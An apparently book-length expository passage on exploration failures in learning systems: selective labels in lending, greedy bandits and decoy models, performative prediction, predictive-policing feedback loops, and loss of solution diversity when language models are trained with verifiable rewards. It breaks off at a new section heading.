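If only seven of the first ten borrowers in group B repay, the bank estimates a repayment rate of 70% and stops lending to the group. Retraining then leaves the estimate at 70%, because there are no new loans to learn from. The chance of seven or fewer repayments in ten loans is 32%. With 100 initial loans, the chance that the estimate starts below 75% is still about 9%. Four out of five of the refused applicants would have repaid, and the bank gives up an expected profit of 0.2 on each refusal.

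The bank's own checks would not reveal the mistake, because all its borrowers now come from group A. It predicts that 90% of them will repay, and about 90% do. Like any agent that stops trying acts it has rejected, the bank corrects only its overestimates.

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome the predictor should learn to predict. The problem also arises outside lending. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that judges observe reoffending only among defendants they release before trial, and hospitals learn the final diagnosis only for patients they test.

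One common response is to train and evaluate the predictor on accepted applicants as if they were the whole population. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) reports that lenders call this the "known good-bad" approach. Another is reject inference, in which the lender fills in refused applicants' outcomes by extrapolating from accepted ones. Case-based decision theory allows something similar, since Gilboa and Schmeidler let an agent's memory include hypothetical cases. But if the bank fills in group B's outcomes from its own 70% estimate, it only adds cases that agree with that mistaken estimate.

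### Checking the assumptions of the optimality theorem

The strongest result for case-based agents was that occasionally raising the aspiration level H leads them to the best act with probability one. Ordinary retraining departs from each of the main assumptions behind that result.

| The theorem assumes | A retrained credit model |
|---|---|
| Finitely many acts, each of which the agent can retry | The bank can rarely call back a refused applicant and has to wait for a similar one |
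| Payoffs that don't depend on past choices | Refusals and interest rates can change who applies and who repays |
| A complete record, re-scored at every update | The record has no outcomes for refused applicants, and the bank may discard old loans |
| Upward pushes to H that never end | The bank keeps the same cut-off, 75% in the example |
| No similarity between acts | One set of weights usually scores every applicant |

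The bank keeps refusing group B because ordinary retraining has no mechanism that makes refusing less attractive as refusals accumulate. Suppose the bank instead gave cumulative scores to two acts, lending to group B and refusing it. Its ten loans had an average payoff of −0.2, and it has since refused 1,000 applicants for a payoff of 0 each. With the aspiration level H at 0, lending scores −2 and refusing scores 0. Raising H to 0.1 lowers the score for refusing to −100 and the score for lending only to −3, so the bank would lend to group B again. Under ordinary retraining, the estimate for group B stays at 70% however many applicants the bank refuses.

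Re-scoring is less of a problem because each time the bank retrains, it can refit the model to all the outcomes it has kept, so an early loan need not carry an outdated score. But keeping more data doesn't supply outcomes that nobody observed. In a simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a lender that reused data from its earlier models did almost exactly as well as one that used only its latest accepted applicants.

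When a model uses the same weights for all applicants, each repaid loan can make its predictions for refused applicants worse. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay. Nine-tenths of applicants have a feature x = −1, and the rest have x = 1. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ can range from 0 to an upper limit, say 5. The bank accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0.

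If the bank fits the model to every applicant's outcome, the best fit is θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, and the bank accepts them all. But if the bank starts with any θ above 0, it lends only to the tenth of applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so the best fit to their outcomes is the highest θ allowed. At θ = 5, the model predicts a 99% chance of repayment for this group and 0.7% for the other nine-tenths, who would also have repaid.

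This is an extreme case, because no permitted θ describes the population correctly. A model with a separate estimate for each value of x would at least not have become more pessimistic about the majority. The example doesn't show how often retraining goes this wrong.

Gilboa and Schmeidler stress that their optimality results hold only if a problem recurs long enough in the same form, and that they designed case-based theory mainly for problems that don't. They did not claim that their theorem covers predictors retrained on the outcomes of their own decisions.

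### When varied applicants do the exploring

In the first lending example, all members of group B look alike to the bank. Suppose the bank also knows their incomes, and its expected profit on a loan to a member is w + x, where x depends on income and is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The true value of w is 0.2, but after a bad start the bank estimates it at −0.2.

The bank still lends to the 30% of the group with x above 0.2. It expects an average profit of 0.15 on these loans but earns 0.55, so it raises its estimate of w and lends to more of the group, without needing to explore deliberately. If x ranged only from −0.1 to 0.1, nobody in the group would get a loan and the estimate would stay at −0.2.

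A contextual bandit is a bandit problem in which the agent sees such features before each choice. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that greedy choice can do as well as the best exploring algorithms, up to a constant factor, if the contexts are varied enough. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires the people selected for an act to vary in every combination of features, whatever linear rule the agent uses to select them. The proof covers two acts whose payoffs are linear in the features, and some related nonlinear payoffs. Without the condition, greedy choice succeeds in some runs and has linear regret in others.

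Covariate diversity is hard to satisfy in lending. A rule that refuses everyone in group B selects only members of group A, so the selected borrowers don't vary by group. Assuming covariate diversity therefore excludes populations where such a refusal could occur.

The result in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) requires less variation. In the paper's model, an adversary chooses the features in each round, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ then shifts each one slightly. If a single set of weights determines the payoffs of all acts, greedy choice needs no initial data. With d features, its regret after T rounds is at most of order √(Td)/σ², up to logarithmic factors, so halving σ quadruples the bound.

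If each act has its own weights, the agent also needs a "warm start" of initial observations of each act. The number needed doesn't depend on T, but it grows as the noise shrinks. Kannan and colleagues prove that with too few observations, regret is linear on some problems with a probability that doesn't vanish. Lending resembles this case, because a bank learns nothing about how loans turn out when it refuses an applicant.

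Other results also favor greedy choice. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that greedy choice comes within logarithmic factors of the lowest average regret any algorithm could achieve, if the contexts vary a little at random and the agent starts with correct probabilities over the possible weights. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Bietti and colleagues, in which greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. But a bank can't assume that greedy choice will do well on its own problem, so it needs a way to check.

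### The exact condition for greedy choice to fail

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give a precise condition in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. Their agent knows a finite list of possible payoff functions, which includes the true one. Each function assigns a mean payoff to every act. In each round, the agent finds the function that best fits its observations and takes the act with the highest mean payoff under that function.

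Greedy choice can fail forever if and only if the list contains a decoy. A decoy is a function f′ whose best act a′ satisfies

f′(a′) = f(a′) < f(a*),

where f is the true function and a* is the truly best act. An agent that believes the decoy keeps choosing a′ and receives exactly the average payoff it expects, so nothing it observes contradicts its belief.

Suppose two acts have mean payoffs of 0.7 and 0.5. If the list includes a function that assigns them means of 0.3 and 0.5, that function is a decoy. An agent that believes the decoy is correct will take the second act forever. But if the agent knows that the means add up to 1.2, no decoy is possible. Once it has tried the second act often enough to know that its mean is 0.5, it can infer that the first act's mean is 0.7.

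Knowing the form of the payoff function is often not enough. Suppose a website chooses whether an advertisement has a picture and whether its text is long. The payoff is 0.6a + 0.2b, where a is 1 with a picture and −1 without, and b is 1 for long text and −1 for short. The best advertisement has a picture and long text, and its payoff is 0.8. An advertisement with a picture and short text has a payoff of 0.4.

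The function 0.2 a − 0.2 b is a decoy, because its best choice is a picture with short text and it also predicts 0.4 for that choice. Slivkins and colleagues show that almost every problem with linear payoffs and no contexts has such a decoy. The same is true if the agent knows only that similar acts have similar payoffs.

If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one observation of each act, it has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's best act in every later round, so its expected regret is linear. Without a decoy, regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever initial data the agent has. Slivkins and colleagues note that problems that have no decoy are easy for any algorithm that stops choosing an act once it is confident of the act's payoff and knows the act is suboptimal.

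Their lower bound on the failure probability can be extremely small. With two acts and means that are multiples of 0.1, it is roughly e^(−200), up to a constant in the exponent. The true probability can be much higher. It was about one in four in the earlier example of greedy choice between two acts.

When decisions depend on context, a decoy must correctly predict the outcome of every choice the agent would make while believing it. A model that underestimates group B's repayment enough to refuse the whole group is a decoy if it is right about group A. In the income example, whether there is a decoy depends on which values of w the bank considers possible. If the bank allows w to be below −0.5, it could end up refusing everyone in group B and never find out that w is 0.2. If it rules out values below −0.4, the group B applicants with the highest incomes always get loans, and their repayments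 eventually reveal w.

According to Slivkins and colleagues, sufficiently diverse contexts rule out decoys when payoffs are linear. But if the agent assumes only that similar people and acts have similar payoffs, nearly every problem has a decoy even with contexts. A flexible credit model may therefore need deliberate exploration more than a simple linear one, because success with one kind of applicant is weaker evidence about the others. However, if the bank uses the linear model and the truth isn't linear, the truth may not be on the bank's list, and the guarantee no longer applies.

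### Predictions that change what they predict

So far, a borrower's chance of repaying hasn't depended on the prediction. But a bank that expects a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the predicted outcome. They study what happens when a developer repeatedly deploys a model and fits a new one to the resulting data.

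A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when each model is evaluated on the data that result from its own deployment. The two models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction.

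Applied to loans, their example works as follows. Half of borrowers are of a riskier type, and the other half are of a safer one. The bank predicts default with probability 0.5 + θ for the riskier type and 0.5 − θ for the safer type. The true probabilities are 0.5 + (μ + εθ) and 0.5 − (μ + εθ), where ε measures how strongly predictions affect outcomes. Fitting the data produced by θ gives a new value of μ + εθ. The stable value is therefore

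μ/(1 − ε),

whereas the value that minimizes average squared error, counting the effect on borrowers, is

μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a bank that starts at θ = 0.2 moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25.

| Model | Predicted default rate, riskier type | Actual default rate, riskier type | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
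| Optimal model (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are correct, so retraining gives the bank no reason to change them. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the two types. This makes its predicted probabilities less accurate, but it also makes borrowers' behavior more predictable, and the second effect is larger. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error. Riskier borrowers default more often under this model than under the stable one, so neither they nor the bank would necessarily prefer it.

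Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the error measure is suitably smooth and curved. The starting model then doesn't affect the final one, unlike in lock-in, where early luck determines the result. They also show that the stable and optimal models are close if the response is weak. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews later work that extends the convergence results to settings where several predictors retrain at the same time.

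If outcomes respond too strongly to the predictions, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, and all use it otherwise. A forecast of 0% then causes a jam, so the retrained predictor forecasts 100%. That forecast prevents a jam, so the next one is 0% again, and the forecasts alternate forever.

These results assume that the developer observes everyone's outcome after each deployment. Valdrighi and colleagues show that convergence can fail without this assumption. In their example where everyone repays, predictions have no effect on borrowers, yet one round of retraining on accepted applicants moves θ as far as possible from the right value.

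### Feedback loops in lending and policing

A lender can't directly measure how much it loses by refusing people, because it never observes whether they would have repaid. Researchers therefore often use simulations, in which they know every outcome.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, taking initial credit scores from real data. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%, and the model's training also penalized unequal average scores for Black and white applicants. After each deployment, credit scores rose for people more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, and the changes were larger for people with higher predictions. In the main setting, a person with an 80% chance of repaying and a prediction of 90% gained 50 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 13.5 points.

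The researchers compared each lender's final model with the stable model of an "oracle" that saw every applicant's outcome. Retraining only on accepted applicants produced a model farther from the oracle's than the researchers' own method did, which uses actual outcomes for accepted applicants and a range of possible repayment probabilities for refused ones. The range is based on the assumption that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. If the probability can change by at most 0.15 per unit of distance between applicants, an applicant one unit away from borrowers who repay half the time has a 35% to 65% chance of repaying.

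By the end, the average limits for refused applicants were about 16% and 24%, so refusing them was usually right by the lender's own standard. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the models were distorted than that wrongful refusals were widespread. Averaged over ten runs, the distance between the method's final weights and the oracle's was 0.212. When the researchers overstated the 0.15 limit by half, the distance rose to 0.282, but the average prediction error stayed at 0.336.

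In predictive policing, a program forecasts where crime will occur and the police patrol those places more heavily. *FairSense* (2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which a short-lived rise in crime or a bad forecast brings more police to an area, they discover more crime there, and the new records lead the program to forecast more crime in the same area.

Suppose a patrol discovers one crime a day on average in either of two districts. The police have spent ten days in each and recorded 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. If they always patrol the district with more recorded crimes, then after another 100 days the first has about 111 and the second still has 10. The first district now accounts for about 92% of recorded crime, although the two are equally dangerous.

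The total number of records works like a cumulative score with H at 0, since every crime discovered counts in favor of going back. Dividing by the number of patrol days would give about 1.01 crimes a day in the first district and 1 in the second, so the apparent difference would nearly vanish. But averaging solves only part of the problem, because a district with a misleadingly low average might still get no further patrols. Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they also come from districts without patrols.

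*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems in Baltimore. Racial bias in where police went grew over time in most scenarios. In the exceptions, one group received more police attention at the start, but attention was shifting toward the other by the end. The study suggests that bias might have grown again in a longer simulation as this shift continued, which is plausible but untested. The researchers chose not to extend the runs because underlying crime patterns would also have changed, making the effect of the feedback loop hard to isolate.

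### Remedies and who bears their cost

The most direct remedy is to approve a small share of otherwise refused applicants at random. At a rate of 1%, the bank in the first example would make 100 loans for every 10,000 group B applicants it would otherwise refuse. If the true repayment rate is 80%, these loans earn an expected profit of 20 and, together with the first ten loans, give the bank an 87% chance of raising its estimate to at least 75%. But if the true rate were 60%, the same loans would lose 60 on average, and about 40 borrowers would default.

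Random approvals alone may not correct a model with shared weights. In Valdrighi and colleagues' example, if the bank approves 1% of the majority it would otherwise refuse, these applicants all repay but make up only about 8% of borrowers. The best fit is then θ = 2.4, which still gives the majority only an 8% chance of repaying. As with Alice's occasional bottles of Chianti, the new evidence is correct but has little effect on the average.

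To correct this, the bank can weight each outcome by one divided by its probability of being observed. Each randomly approved applicant then counts 100 times, so the weighted data match the whole population. The best fit returns to θ = 0, and the bank accepts everyone. But the weighting also amplifies noise. If 25 of the 100 randomly approved borrowers in group B defaulted instead of the expected 20, the weighted data would contain 500 extra defaults.

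Weighting also requires some randomness in the lending decisions. Under a strict cut-off, a refused applicant's probability of getting a loan is zero, and no weight can make up for the missing outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues tested a related correction that combines weights with predicted outcomes. It diverged in their simulation, and they suggest the strict cut-off may be the reason. Their own method avoids such weights, but it uses a similarity limit that can't be learned from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, they estimated this limit from a small number of randomly accepted applicants.

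Optimistic estimates lead the bank to explore groups it is uncertain about. Suppose it adds two standard errors to each estimated repayment rate. After seven repayments in ten loans, the optimistic estimate for group B is 99%, so the bank continues to lend. If the true rate were 60%, it would typically stop after about 43 loans, with 17 defaults and a loss of about 26. If the true rate were 70%, which is closer to the cut-off, it would stop after about 340 loans and lose about 67. If the bank instead approved 1% of applicants at random, it would need 4,300 applicants to make 43 loans, and it would continue to make bad loans after it was clear that the group was below the cut-off. With a fixed margin of two standard errors, the bank can still stop lending to a good group after bad luck, so standard optimistic algorithms increase the margin slowly over time.

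Employers face the same choice when they screen résumés. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares an algorithm that explores with a firm's human recruiters and with ordinary supervised learning, which trains on past outcomes without exploring. Selective labels also complicate this comparison. If an algorithm picks someone the firm didn't interview, the researchers don't know how the interview would have gone.

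A lender may be able to use disagreement among its staff instead of random approvals. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses variation in which decision-maker handles each case. If chance determines which loan officer handles an application, the more lenient officers' loans provide evidence about people stricter officers would have refused. This costs nothing extra, but it provides no direct evidence about applicants every officer refuses. If a single model replaces the officers, this variation disappears.

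Who exploration can harm depends on the decision. A randomly approved borrower gets a loan they would otherwise have been denied, but defaulting can harm them as well as the bank. Releasing a defendant whom a court considers dangerous puts other people at risk. In a medical trial, exploration can mean giving a patient a drug that doctors believe is worse. Kannan and colleagues note that people may find it repugnant to harm someone today for the benefit of hypothetical people later, but that failing to explore can also be unfair. The bank's records show every exploratory loan that ended in default, but not which rejected applicants in group B would have repaid, so a manager who judges by the records will tend to explore too little.

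Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, that explores only when it has evidence that exploration is necessary. It starts by choosing greedily and tests whether the observations of each act vary enough for the algorithm's estimates to improve at the expected rate. If they don't, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm. Greedy-First keeps the usual regret guarantee without requiring covariate diversity, and it will probably never explore if the contexts are diverse. The test also identifies which act lacks evidence, so a decision-maker can choose whether to assign people to that act at random or give it up.

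## Language models trained on their own rewarded outputs

Developers training a language model can have it attempt the same problem many times, whereas a bank sees at most one outcome per applicant. In math and programming, a computer can check every attempt. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. Training on scored attempts changes these probabilities, so the model resembles the agents that reinforce choice probabilities, except that each act is a whole answer.

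### One round of training

The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text, and a set of problems whose answers a program can check. In each round, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight. The payoff is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer's advantage is its payoff minus the group's mean payoff. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

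Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the formula for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that also divides by the standard deviation of the group's payoffs:

advantage = (payoff − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

| Correct answers out of 8 | Group mean | Payoff minus mean: correct, wrong | GRPO advantage: correct, wrong |
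|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none, 0 | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875, −0.125 | 2.65, −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125, −0.875 | 0.38, −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0, none | no update |

The group's mean reward replaces the aspiration level H and changes with the model's own performance. A correct answer therefore receives a smaller advantage the more often the model succeeds. *ASymPO* (2026) notes that the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the upward and downward adjustments are meant to balance.

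If all eight payoffs are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Cui and colleagues drop such groups from training. This makes sense when all eight answers are correct, but groups in which all eight are wrong are dropped too. Their mean payoff is 0, so each wrong answer exactly meets the standard. With a fixed H of 0.5, training would instead make all eight wrong answers less likely.

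In Gilboa and Schmeidler's terms, the group mean is realistic but not ambitious, because nothing raises it above what the model achieves. It resembles their aspiration level only in its formula, and their theorems don't apply. The algorithm computes a new mean for each group and doesn't rescore old answers. The model draws its answers at random, so it never rules one out completely. All answers also share the same parameters, so training on one problem changes the answers to others.

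### Solutions that rarely come up

Training can reinforce only the answers in the sampled group. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 0.99⁸, or 92%, chance of containing no correct answer. The table shows this chance for other cases.

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | 8 answers | 32 answers | 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 3% | almost 0 |
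| 1% | 92% | 72% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 60% |

Training usually returns to each problem several times. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained on about 7,500 math problems 20 times, sampling eight answers to each problem every time, or 160 answers per problem. A solution whose probability stayed at 1% would have a 20% chance of never appearing in those 160 answers, and one that stayed at 0.1% would have an 85% chance.

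A correct method can also lose probability even if the model never samples it. Suppose the model solves a problem by a common method 60% of the time and by a rare one 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Suppose also that a group of eight answers contains five by the common method and three failures, so their advantages before scaling are 0.375 and −0.625. If each kind of answer has its own softmax score and the step size is 0.1, the common method rises to 68.5% and the rare one falls to 0.95%. If the common method had started at 20% and the group had contained two successes and six failures, the rare method would have risen to 1.08%. In this simplified model, rare methods start to lose probability once the model is already fairly good at the problem.

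Losing the rare method does no harm on that problem, because the common one has the same payoff, but the loss matters if the rare method is the only one that works on another problem.

### Falling entropy

Researchers often measure how concentrated a model's choices are by their entropy, −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible next tokens. With two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%.

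Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and programming problems. Without measures to preserve it, entropy fell sharply at the start and then continued toward zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%. Accuracy R and entropy S closely followed the curve

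R = b − a eˢ,

where a and b depend on the model and data. The curve implies that accuracy can't rise above b − a, its value when entropy runs out.

Their derivation shows that entropy falls when tokens that are already likely have high advantages, and rises when unlikely tokens do. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the fall. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy changes rests on an unreasonable assumption, but it also treats the collapse as a real problem. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) says that GRPO and another standard algorithm, PPO, still often suffer from entropy collapse, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose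 entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

Low entropy alone doesn't show that exploration has failed, because an agent that has correctly settled on the best act also has entropy near zero. Accuracy may level off because the model has stopped exploring, or because it has already learned most of what it can from the training problems. To tell which, researchers need to know whether the model has lost solutions it could once produce.

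### When the base model catches up

A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p in each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy in one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

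Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in math, programming and visual reasoning. Their math tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

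With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

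They then tested whether lower entropy or small group size explained the narrowing. Making the trained model's output more random, until its entropy matched the base model's, helped slightly but did not restore its coverage, so lower entropy accounts for only part of the narrowing. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 also helped only slightly, which is less surprising given that a group of 32 still has a 72% chance of missing a solution that each sample has a 1% chance of finding.

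The trained model is still more useful to someone who needs one answer and can't check it. But the base model's advantage at large k matters for further training, because training can't reward solutions that the model no longer produces.

### New abilities after longer training

NVIDIA researchers developed ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to test whether training achieves more when it continues for thousands of steps with measures to preserve exploration. According to Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) in *The Invisible Leash?*, ProRL's developers argue that narrowing occurs mainly where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand its abilities in other areas.

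Wu and colleagues checked this question by question, using 1,024 to 16,384 attempts for most comparisons. The second version of the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model didn't, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both solved 2,388. If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced similar numbers of gains and losses, so the excess of losses is hard to explain by chance, although some individual gains could be.

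The gains were mostly outside math. On three puzzle tasks, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base model also reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% of questions and ProRL solved 30%.

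ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 answers per problem. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from that point with 512 answers per problem, and performance rose again, while it declined in a run that kept using 16. *The Invisible Leash?* shares six of its eight authors with *BroRL*, so the two papers don't represent opposing camps. Both treat too little exploration as a weakness of current practice, not as a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

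Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using large groups. In a simplified training step, the answers in the group always shift probability toward correct answers, while answers outside the group can shift it toward or away from them. The effect of the answers outside the group shrinks as the group grows. In their simulation, some correct tokens lost probability with small groups, but none did with very large ones. In the comparison with ProRL, more samples per problem restarted progress in one model, but this doesn't show that the model solved problems its base model could never have solved.

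### What the 2026 papers conclude

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing to training too long on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and a model with that rate is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. Further training on the problem can't improve pass@256, but it continues to concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

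In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, most of the accuracy gain came early. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided much of the loss in pass@256.

They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. Luck could account for some of these gains. If the base model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without any training. Chen and colleagues examined this kind of noise, but a second experiment gives stronger evidence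 of real gains. When they updated the model only on groups in which every answer was wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updating only on groups with more successes tended to lower it.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) reach a more skeptical conclusion from a 1-billion-parameter model. Between an early and a late stage of training, its single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high starting pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge. They also tested whether a simple classifier could detect planted arithmetic errors from the model's internal activity, and the classifier did about equally well at every stage.

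This fits the view that training made existing skills more reliable, but the evidence is narrow. The pass@256 test used 128 problems, so the increase was only three problems, and the first model in the comparison had already been trained for 200 steps. Wu and colleagues compared a trained model from the same family with its starting model over several math benchmarks and found 83 gains and 104 losses. Coverage can therefore rise on one benchmark and fall across a wider set.

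*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but had one by the end. The paper interprets them as new reasoning behavior. However, a feature can become useful during training without giving the model a solution it could never have found before.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as new. A softmax model gives every possible answer some probability, so in a strict sense training never makes an impossible answer possible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how better use of existing skills can still let a model solve new problems. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts and has a 22% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training on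 shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time.

This helps when solutions are rare, because the model can practice the parts without first solving the whole. It still needs some initial success. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers good answers well enough. It also cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from earlier training, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

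Together, the studies show that ordinary training often makes a model lose some solutions while making others much more reliable. Whether this narrowing happens depends on how long training lasts, how many answers the model samples and which problems it trains on.

### Moving the baseline

If the group mean acts like an aspiration level, raising or lowering it should affect exploration. In a group of eight wrong answers, if the algorithm subtracts 0.1 less than the mean from each reward, every answer has an advantage of +0.1 and the model becomes more likely to repeat them. If it subtracts 0.1 more than the mean, every answer has an advantage of −0.1 and probability moves to answers outside the group.

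Charles Arnal and colleagues lower the baseline in AsymRE, a method for off-policy training, in which the answers come from an older version of the model or another source. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), they wanted to prioritize learning from successes and justified the change by analyzing a bandit problem.

Failures are harder to handle in off-policy training, where a model learns from stored answers. When a model trains on fresh answers, it rarely repeats a failure that has become unlikely, so training lowers that failure's probability less and less. A stored failure can be reused many times, and each time the algorithm lowers its probability further. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that without safeguards this eventually makes the model's behavior degenerate. A lower baseline weakens the effect of failures but also limits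 what the model can learn from them.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds that the baseline can change what the model learns on average when it trains on older answers, but not when it trains on fresh ones. It interprets AsymRE's shift as a form of pessimism, a standard way to keep an agent from overrating options that its data cover poorly. AsymRE is therefore meant to provide stability, and its use doesn't show that a low aspiration level helps a model explore.

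Chen and colleagues' comparisons include a shift in the other direction, although they don't describe it that way. One of their algorithms weights correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1. Another, from an earlier paper, reduces the weight of correct answers to +0.3. Apart from a change in step size, the first is equivalent to subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from payoffs of 1 and 0, and the second to subtracting 0.77. Pass@256 on Minerva was 80.9% for the base model, 72.4% after training with the lower baseline and 77.9% after training with the higher one.

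The higher baseline preserved more solutions, as the analogy suggests. But on average over fresh answers, both baselines move the model in the same direction, so the difference must come from the limited number of samples, the reuse of answers over several updates, the step size or some combination of these. Chung and colleagues' bandit results show that a baseline can matter because samples are limited, but this comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

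The experiment with all-wrong groups is closer to a dissatisfied agent. Each wrong answer counted as −1, with no group mean to cancel it out, so the model moved away from its failures without having seen a success. Chen and colleagues' final method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to such groups and skips problems that the model often solves. On the 2025 AIME math competition, it raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the Minerva and OlympiadBench benchmarks, it roughly matched the base model. Its single-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. All these results come from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

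These experiments show that failures carry useful information that the group mean can cancel out. None of them tests Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of occasionally raising H and letting it fall back, so the idea that this rule would help a language model as it helps a case-based agent remains an analogy.

### Rewarding novelty

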